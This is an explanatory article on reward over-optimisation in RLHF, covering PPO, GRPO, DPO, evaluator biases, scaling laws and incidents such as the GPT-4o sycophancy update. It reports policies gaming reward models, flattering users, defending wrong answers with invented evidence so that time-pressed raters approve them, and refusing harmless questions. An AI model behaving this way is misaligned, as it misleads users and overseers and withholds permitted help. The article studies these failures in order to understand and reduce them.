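Subtracting the mean matters because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If all four raw scores were positive, the update would push up the probability of every sampled response, and which responses gained overall would depend heavily on which were sampled. Subtracting the mean removes most of that noise without changing the direction of the average update.

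An error in one score can change the advantages of every response in the group. If the fourth response is as bad as before but the evaluator mistakenly gives it 2.9, the mean rises to 2.6 and the advantages become +0.5, −0.2, −0.6 and +0.3. The update then makes the bad response more likely and two decent ones less likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) builds on the assumption that over-optimisation often comes from advantages with the wrong sign. This is plausible because the sign determines whether a response gains or loses probability, while the size of the advantage only affects how fast.

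### PPO and GRPO

Sampling responses from a large model is slow, so developers would like to update the policy several times on each batch. But after the first update, the batch no longer comes from the current policy, and repeated updates on old samples can ruin the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO to address this problem.

PPO tracks the ratio between each token's probability under the new policy and under the policy that produced the batch. For a token with a positive advantage, further increases in the ratio no longer raise the objective once it passes 1.2. For a negative advantage, further decreases no longer raise the objective once the ratio falls below 0.8. This clipping does not apply if the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, so the update can still correct it. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores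 scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1, clipping averaged 0.82. Penalising the KL divergence from the previous policy averaged 0.74 at best, and using no limit averaged −0.39.

This clip limits how far the policy moves from a version a few steps old, while the KL penalty described above limits how far it moves from the starting model. Ten rounds could therefore each raise a token's probability by a factor of 1.2, making it about six times as likely overall, without triggering the clip.

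PPO's other main part is a value network, which takes an unfinished response and predicts its final score. If the prediction drops from 1.2 to 0.4 after a certain token, PPO attributes most of the drop to that token. For language models, the value network is usually about as large as the policy, so it requires a lot of extra memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it must make a prediction at every token but the evaluator normally gives only one score, at the end.

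*DeepSeekMath* (2024) removed the value network. Its method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), keeps PPO's clipping but computes advantages from a group of responses, as in the example above. It then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores and applies the result to every token in the response. GRPO also subtracts the KL penalty directly from the objective, whereas InstructGPT's version of PPO subtracted it from the score token by token. With 64 responses per question, a β of 0.04 and a learned evaluator, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek later used GRPO on a much larger general-purpose model, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits it with bringing that model closer to human preferences and improving its benchmark results.

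Dividing by the standard deviation changes which prompts the policy learns most from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, gives the example of a group that splits seven to one. If the marks are either right or wrong, that group's standard deviation is 0.33, so the division triples its advantages. An evenly split group has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its advantages double. The division therefore gives nearly unanimous groups more weight relative to evenly split ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups whose marks all agree. Bay and Yearick (2026) showed in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for right-or-wrong marks the standard deviation equals the size of the training update, so the variants are different ways of treating that number.

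The division is probably riskier with a learned evaluator. If eight responses are equally good, noise in the evaluator can still make their scores differ by a few hundredths of a point. Division makes those differences as large as the ones in a group where some responses are clearly better than others, so the policy trains on noise as strongly as it would on real differences in quality.

GRPO also affects response length, because it averages the loss over each response's tokens. Each token in a bad 1,000-token response is penalised half as much as each token in a bad 500-token response, so a policy can reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong answer by making it longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the same averaging in all five of the open-source PPO implementations it examined. Dividing by a constant instead of the response length made wrong answers substantially shorter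 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. So when responses get longer during training, the evaluator may be only part of the cause, or not a cause at all.

Those mathematics experiments used a rule-based check and no KL penalty. The usual reason for leaving the penalty out is that a rule doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes, whereas a learned evaluator may.

### Direct preference optimisation

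The formula for the optimal policy takes a score and gives a policy. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that it also works backwards. Take the logarithm of both sides and rearrange:

r(*x*, *y*) = β ln( π\*(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) ) + β ln Z(*x*).

Any policy is therefore the optimal policy for some score, and dividing its probabilities by the starting model's reveals what that score is. The awkward term is Z, which nobody can compute. But Z depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z cancels. What remains is

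P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ( β ln(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)) − β ln(π(*b*)/π₀(*b*)) ).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on human comparisons with the same cross-entropy loss that would otherwise train a separate evaluator. The policy serves as its own evaluator, with an implied score of β ln(π/π₀). Training requires neither a value network nor newly sampled responses. This form does not restrict which preferences the model can express, because any set of Bradley-Terry scores can be written this way by adding a constant to the scores for each prompt, which leaves the preferences unchanged.

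Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the preferred response's probability and halved the rejected one's, relative to the starting model. The implied scores are +0.07 and −0.07, so the predicted probability that the preferred response wins the comparison is only 53%. For the prediction to reach 73%, the ratio between the two probabilities has to change by a factor of 22,000 from its value in the starting model. A small β therefore lets DPO move the policy very far from the starting model, as it does in reinforcement learning.

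Each DPO training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, in proportion to how wrong the implied scores are. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. With it, DPO did well in their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had used, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. In a direct comparison, people chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time.

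DPO has limits that are not obvious from its derivation. It learns only from preference data (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024), so it can't use a program's test results unless someone first turns them into comparisons. It is also equivalent to reinforcement learning only if the network can represent the optimal policy exactly. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that the two methods minimise the KL divergence between the network's policy and the optimal one in opposite directions. DPO heavily penalises a policy for missing responses that the optimal policy would often give, so a limited network learns to cover all of them. With reinforcement learning, the same network concentrates on some of the good responses, because the penalty is for giving responses that the optimal policy would rarely give.

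Without a separate reward model, the implied score is still an approximation because it comes from a finite set of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and two related methods over-optimise too.

### Why equal divergence is not equal optimisation

Two of these methods at the same KL divergence from the starting model may have optimised the proxy score by different amounts, because KL divergence also counts changes that don't affect the score. Suppose a policy learns to open every response with a phrase that the starting model used once in a thousand times. That change alone adds 6.9 nats, which puts the policy further from the starting model than best-of-1,000 would, even if the phrase has no effect on the proxy score.

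Best-of-n produces very little divergence that doesn't help raise the score, because it selects responses only by their score. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy that the last step produced, so incidental changes can accumulate. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning took far more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it.

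*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) measured how far each method's average proxy score fell short of the highest that any policy could reach at the same divergence. Best-of-n was at or near this limit for every n, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well below it at every divergence tested. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for best-of-n's result. It proves, for a simplified language model, that the best-of-n distribution approaches the KL-penalised optimum as responses get longer. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) connects best-of-n to the KL-penalised optimum for models with memory.

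Even two ways of filtering the same samples can produce different win rates at the same divergence. Instead of taking the best of 16, a developer could keep sampling until a response clears a fixed score. If about 16% of responses clear it, this method has a divergence of 1.84 nats, the same as best-of-16. By Beirami and colleagues' formulas, the evaluator would rate its responses above a fresh sample 92% of the time, compared with 94% for best-of-16.

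Divergence remains a useful measure within a single method, where Gao and colleagues found clean, repeatable trends. For comparisons between methods, they suggest the proxy score as another possible measure, since optimisation raises it directly. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike, though not identical, when plotted against the proxy score. But they had to re-centre and rescale proxy scores before they could compare different evaluators.

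## What evaluators wrongly reward

Stiennon and colleagues deliberately over-trained a policy against their evaluator and published some of the summaries it wrote. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old Reddit user who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and later included profanity. Its summaries of other posts repeated the same phrases and misspellings, and two of them ended with "pls halp". The evaluator scored these summaries highly, though no careful labeler would choose them.

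A reward model can mispredict what people would prefer, and more comparisons can fix that. But raters can also be mistaken, for example when they approve a fluent answer that is false. More comparisons from those raters then only train the reward model to reproduce the mistake more accurately.

Some errors are accidents of training. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because those tokens happen to raise the score. Most of the well-studied errors, though, involve surface features such as length, formatting and tone. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the exploitation of such features the most common form of reward hacking. Surface features often accompany quality in the training data, and a policy can usually add them more easily than it can improve the content. Optimisation then magnifies the error. If an evaluator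 gives lists an undeserved bonus of half a point, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a list over equally good prose by about 148.

### Length

The best-known of these errors is a preference for long responses. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues optimised a policy against an evaluator trained on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting responses as long and lower in quality.

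Some newer evaluators have the opposite problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent evaluators and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model. They took a set of school mathematics questions, each with a wrong answer and a correct answer of similar length (184 and 171 words on average), and had a language model pad the correct answers to an average of 477 words. An unbiased evaluator would choose the correct answer over the wrong one as often after padding as before.

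The DeBERTa evaluator did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but chose the correct answer much more often when the correct one was padded. Several newer evaluators were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and apparently overcorrected.

Outside mathematics, longer responses still tend to get higher scores. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between score and length was 0.61 for the DeBERTa evaluator and 0.27 for the newer Skywork-Llama-8B. Some of this is probably deserved, because a longer response can be more complete. For training a policy, the correlation that matters is among responses to the same prompt, since the general level of scores for a prompt has no effect. When Fein and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt, this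 correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five evaluators. Recent evaluators seem to have a fairly small length bias whose direction varies from one evaluator to the next.

### Formatting, jargon and vagueness

Surface features tend to occur together, so a correlation cannot show which of them raises the score. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore changed one feature at a time in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite a response to add a feature, such as a list, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They paired these two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should roughly cancel. They made about 100 pairs for each of five features, and three people judged each pair. The researchers then compared the majority's choices with those of four evaluators trained on the same public dataset and three commercial language models acting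 as judges.

The four evaluators chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time. People liked lists too, and the evaluators disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For both jargon and vagueness (making many general claims instead of a few specific ones), they disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

The disagreement rate across all five features was 39.4%. Much of this may be noise in human choices, since InstructGPT's evaluator disagreed with its own labelers on about 28% of ordinary comparisons. The results for jargon and vagueness are too bad for noise to explain.

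The training data is part of the cause. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons that the evaluators had learned from. When only one of the two responses contained a list, labelers had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, which is barely a preference. The evaluators amplified these preferences. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with being chosen by the evaluators, compared with −0.12 for the people who judged the rewritten pairs.

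Labelers may have rewarded jargon only because they wanted expertise, which often comes with technical words in ordinary responses. When rewriting separated the two, people mostly chose the plainer version. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature also makes it easier to notice.

Fein and colleagues found two less obvious errors. Moving the correct answer to a different place in a list of options changed the evaluators' accuracy by 2% to 28%. The evaluators' scores also varied with which language model's writing a response resembled. The researchers measured how probable each response was under one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the scores. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but every evaluator had some of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for particular models. A policy could therefore gain a little by imitating a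 model whose style the evaluator scores more highly.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with users or flattery of them. To test evaluators for it, Fein and colleagues first found questions on which each evaluator scored the correct answer highest. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked whether the correct answer still scored highest, as it should even when the suggestion is wrong.

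| Evaluator | Favours the user's answer when it is wrong (ideally 0%) | Favours the user's answer when it is right (ideally 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The DeBERTa evaluator followed the user about equally often whether the user was right or wrong. Of the two Skywork-Qwen evaluators, which were trained with the same recipe, the larger was much less sycophantic. Even the best evaluator dropped a correct answer about a quarter of the time because a user had suggested a wrong one. A policy trained on those scores would often get a higher reward for agreeing with a mistaken user than for correcting them.

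The results were different for questions of opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" When Bharadwaj and colleagues added flattery and agreement to the responses, people chose the sycophantic version about half the time, and the four evaluators did so at a similar rate. Despite the similar overall rates, the evaluators disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of individual pairs.

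The three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time. They date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may behave differently. Still, a developer who replaces a trained evaluator with a prompted language model shouldn't assume this error will go away.

### Confident tone and apologies

Fein and colleagues also tested how evaluators treat uncertainty by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. All five evaluators tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, the evaluators' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A policy optimised on these scores would earn more reward by sounding certain, whether or not it was right.

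In a second test, the researchers labelled the correct answer as low, medium or high confidence and recorded which label produced the highest score. Ideally, an evaluator would favour high confidence on questions where it could identify the correct answer, and lower confidence elsewhere. The correlation between the confidence level an evaluator favoured and its ability to identify the correct answer was 0.35 for the best evaluator and zero for the worst.

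But a policy doesn't always learn its evaluator's bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the evaluators that had favoured blunt wrong answers. After 600 steps, the policy's stated confidence and accuracy still matched the starting model's.

The researchers then repeated the training with a penalty of 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. Responses became shorter, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change.

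Lamparth and colleagues conclude that blocking one way of raising the score pushed the policy towards another. But short responses may simply leave less room for hedging and working out an answer. Either way, a list of an evaluator's biases is not enough to predict which ones a policy will exploit, because that also depends on what else raises the score.

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a training run in which the evaluator had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept apologising and getting inflated scores until training collapsed. This is a single case, and they don't report how much apologies raised the score.

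*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) found that when a user disputed something a chatbot had said, 32.7% of responses contained an explicit apology. The share rose from 22.5% for mild challenges to 42.4% for strong ones. Yet 58.7% of the responses with an apology kept the original claim, not much below the 68.1% of those without one. Training that rewards politeness could produce this pattern, but so could imitation of human writing. The study measured only the models' behaviour, so it does not establish the cause.

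An evaluator can also push a policy towards refusing. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that many policies Anthropic trained while building an early assistant gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. It attributes this to optimising too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness.

The way they collected data made this worse, because in the conversations meant to teach harmlessness, crowdworkers picked the *more* harmful response at each turn. The models therefore had little chance to learn how to answer a harmful request thoughtfully, for example by explaining the problem with it. Meta's Llama 2 later became known for similar behaviour, and a common test was to ask such models how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Lambert warns against blaming RLHF alone for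 these refusals, because the developers' data guidelines and the instructions given to the deployed model also shape them.

### When the raters are wrong

All the tests on factual questions so far used questions with known correct answers, but raters often don't have the correct answer. Wen and colleagues studied what happens when people judge answers they cannot fully check.

In the first of their two tasks, a policy answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers used PPO to train policies against two evaluators, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the second task, a policy wrote programs. The researchers had too few human judgements to train an evaluator, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two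 easiest of a problem's tests, which they chose to imitate the simple checks that people had run in a pilot study.

The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 computing and engineering students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and did not know whether the output came from before or after training. Training barely changed how often the policies were correct, but the evaluators' approval rose in all three settings.

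| Setting | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised evaluator | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general evaluator | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Even before the policy was trained, those judging its answers did only a little better than guessing. After it was trained against the specialised evaluator, they did worse than guessing.

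The policies had become better at defending wrong answers. Before training, an argument might start by supporting one option and end by supporting the other, which evaluators spotted easily. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain the result. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and evaluators approved wrong outputs far less often.

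This was the leading experiment on the subject until Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, as well as problems with all three settings. When they corrected the problems in one setting and ran it again, they found no support for the original claim.

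The bugs affected how the policies were trained but not how people judged the results. People did approve more wrong answers from these policies, so the experiment still shows that raters who are short of time can miss persuasive errors. But it is now weak evidence that ordinary training produces such policies, and its percentages are not a reliable estimate of how often that happens. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. A cruder example appeared in April 2025 in a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

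### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Lambert gives the example of a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model replied that this was "incredibly powerful".

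The release finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, covering things like correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

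The new signal had looked useful by itself, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also included changes to memory and data freshness, each of which had looked beneficial too. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses, so they probably added to the sycophancy. In some conversations, the model's memory of the user made the flattery worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that this happened broadly.

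OpenAI called this an early assessment. Neither explanation includes a training run without the ratings, so the size of their contribution is unknown. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test before its release appeared to like it, so it seems unlikely that the problem was a bad prediction of what users would approve of. Users were rewarding single responses that pleased them, and a thumbs-up does not record whether the advice was good.

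OpenAI's other checks missed the problem. Its automated tests generally gave good results, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI trusted the positive numbers over these impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

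The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The last change would still rely on users' approval, but would measure it after they have had more time to notice bad advice.

### The goblin habit

A year later, OpenAI traced a stranger habit to a reward. Its models had started putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). The company first noticed this in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming. With GPT-5.4, the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI investigated again.

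The words were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The instruction to be playful explained part of the difference.

To find the rest, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the scores of responses generated during reinforcement learning. For the same tasks, it compared responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, favouring the responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI doesn't say how large the bonus was or how the reward was produced. It could have come from an evaluator trained on comparisons, a prompted language model or something else.

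Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as creature words became more common in responses with those instructions, they also increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without them. The same network produces both kinds of response, so a habit learned in one setting can easily appear in another.

The habit also got into later training data. OpenAI reuses some of its models' responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A model trained on such examples is more likely to use these words, even if no reward favours them any longer.

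Mentions of goblins dropped after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, mostly because Nerdy had produced two-thirds of them. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never offered the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did with Nerdy excluded. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to adding an instruction not to mention the creatures.

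## How much over-optimisation occurs: the measurements

None of these cases gives a number for how far a developer can optimise a policy before quality starts to fall. Finding that number requires measuring the true score repeatedly during optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues showed with human judges that approval rises and then falls. But fitting a curve takes many more measurements, and each one needs many labels because the differences between policies are small. Most later studies have therefore used a model instead of human judges.

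### The gold evaluator

Gao and colleagues, whose 2022 study set the design that later work followed, treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this gold reward model to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing, and trained smaller reward models on the rest, as they would have with human comparisons. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

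The smaller reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers left out two even smaller ones that barely beat chance. To make the results comparable, they set the starting model's average gold score to 0 and scaled the scores so that one point equals one standard deviation.

Because gold scores are easy to obtain, the researchers could measure best-of-n for very large n. They sampled one large pool of responses and averaged the gold score of the selected response over all possible subsets of size n. This estimate is much less noisy than one from a fresh batch for each n.

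The design measures how far an evaluator's scores diverge from those of the gold evaluator that labelled its training data as optimisation continues. It can't detect the gold evaluator's own errors. If human labellers approve of confident mistakes, a gold evaluator trained on their choices will probably score those mistakes highly too, and the experiment will count them as good responses. The gold evaluator and the smaller ones are also similar networks, so they may miss the same flaws that people would notice, which would make the measured over-optimisation too low. The labels are also more consistent than human ones, because the gold evaluator always picks the response it scores higher, however close the two scores are, whereas people often disagree.

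One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten responses, a 12-million-parameter evaluator picked "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. From 1,000 responses, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a description of potholes, which scored 0.55. The potholes response scored higher than the correct answer, so a gold score is clearly not the same as quality, though a single prompt proves little and the trends appear only in averages over many prompts.

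### The two laws

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The square root is a natural choice because, for small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, raising one response's probability from 50% to 60% gives a divergence of 0.020 nats. Doubling that change, by raising the probability to 70%, gives 0.082 nats, about four times as much.

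Two simple formulas fit the gold scores well:

best-of-n: R(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)

reinforcement learning: R(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The coefficients *a* and *b* are positive, depend on the evaluator and have to be fitted separately for each method. Roughly, *a* sets how quickly the score improves at first, and *b* sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it.

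The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, *a* − 2*bd*, is zero. This happens at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where the gain is *a*²/(4*b*). With the invented coefficients *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the peak is at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or an n of about 1,400.

| n | Divergence (nats) | *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
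| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The curve is very flat near its top. In this example, 16 samples give 79% of the maximum gain, and increasing the number from 1,400 to 60,000 loses only 7% of that maximum. The gain would fall back to zero only at 25 nats, which would take almost 200 billion samples per prompt. With coefficients like these, a developer would run out of computing power long before best-of-n greatly reduced the gain.

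For reinforcement learning, the slope is *a* − *b* − *b* ln *d*. It reaches zero at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1), where the gain is *b* e^(*a*/*b* − 1). With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2 (also invented), the peak is at *d* = 4.5, or about 20 nats, and the gain is 0.90. The peak is very sensitive to *a*/*b* because it is in an exponent. Lowering *b* from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the peak from 20 nats to 35, so a small error in fitting the coefficients can cause a large error in the predicted stopping point.

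The reinforcement learning formula also can't be right for very small *d*, since it gives the curve an infinite slope at zero. Gao and colleagues tried a version with a finite slope there, but it was substantially worse at predicting what happened at larger divergences.

The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it correctly predicted later results. The researchers chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the new gold scores followed the curve. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which rises roughly in proportion to *d* but bends too much for a straight line to fit well.

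At equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning had a lower gold score than best-of-n at first but eventually peaked higher. The reinforcement learning runs all used PPO without a KL penalty, because adding one had not improved the gold score at a given divergence.

### Evaluator size, data and policy size

Larger evaluators allowed more optimisation and led to higher gold scores. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, the best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with evaluator size, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of *a* worked for every size, and only *b* fell as the evaluator grew. In the best-of-n formula, halving *b* while *a* stays the same doubles the maximum gain and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs.

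More data also helped, but less predictably. Evaluators of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. After one pass through 2,000 comparisons, the average loss on test data was 0.686, against 0.693 for guessing. Four passes through the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684 and did not improve the gold score. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, the same amount of training, lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave much better gold scores. Larger evaluators did not need substantially fewer comparisons than smaller ones to start learning, though the researchers caution that this contradicted some of their other internal results and might be specific to their set-up.

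They also suspected that two evaluators with the same test loss would withstand the same amount of optimisation, whether they reached that loss through a larger network or more data. If so, a developer could judge an evaluator's robustness without training a policy against it. Their own evidence for the idea was weak, and later experiments with other kinds of evaluator count against it.

Policy size had surprisingly little effect on over-optimisation, although a larger policy might be expected to find an evaluator's weaknesses sooner. Policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less. These results held with both a small and a large evaluator, but two policy sizes are too few to establish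 a trend.

### Over-optimisation without a separate evaluator

DPO has no separate reward model whose score can be plotted. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* looked for the same rise and fall by having GPT-4 compare the policy's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven values of β to allow different amounts of divergence. Besides DPO, they tested IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two responses' implied scores, and SLiC, which stops widening the gap once it is large enough.

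With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting model. In runs that allowed a lot of divergence, over-optimisation began after about a quarter of a single pass through the data, and further training made the policy worse. A developer who trains to the end of the dataset could easily miss the best policy.

The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised much less, and hardly at all with IPO. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' findings that policy size made little difference and that larger evaluators were more robust. In DPO the policy is also the evaluator, so a larger policy comes with a larger evaluator.

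Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in *d*, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula did. These data therefore support the rise and fall but don't show which of the two formulas describes it.

For DPO and SLiC, there was little or no correlation between the policy's win rate and how accurately the implied score predicted people's preferences. For IPO, there was a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

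### A joint law for data and divergence

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for how the amount of data affects over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026, proposes one. For M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the best attainable gain grows like

√min(log M, K).

This account implies that a developer with a small divergence budget gains nothing from collecting more comparisons once log M exceeds K. It also implies that moving the policy further is useless, and possibly harmful, once K exceeds log M.

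The paper derives the law from a simplified model in which each possible response has a quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability *p*. The developer sees M comparisons between pairs of responses, and both the pairs and the starting model's responses are chosen without regard to quality. The gain, Δ, is how much better the optimised policy's responses are on average.

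The first half of the proof limits what a divergence of K can achieve. A standard inequality says that the average of any quantity *f* under the optimised policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^*f* under the starting model. Let *f* be a positive number *t* times the amount by which a response's quality exceeds the mean. For a normal distribution, that logarithm is at most *t*²σ²/2, so

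*t*Δ ≤ K + *t*²σ²/2.

Dividing by *t* and choosing *t* = √(2K)/σ, which makes the limit as tight as possible, gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

The second half limits what the data can achieve. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The developer knows nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best suitable response among those compared, and on average no more than 2*p*M of them are suitable. A similar calculation shows that the best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. Adding one to the count, for the option of choosing a response of average quality, gives

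Δ ≤ σ√(2 ln(1 + 2*p*M)).

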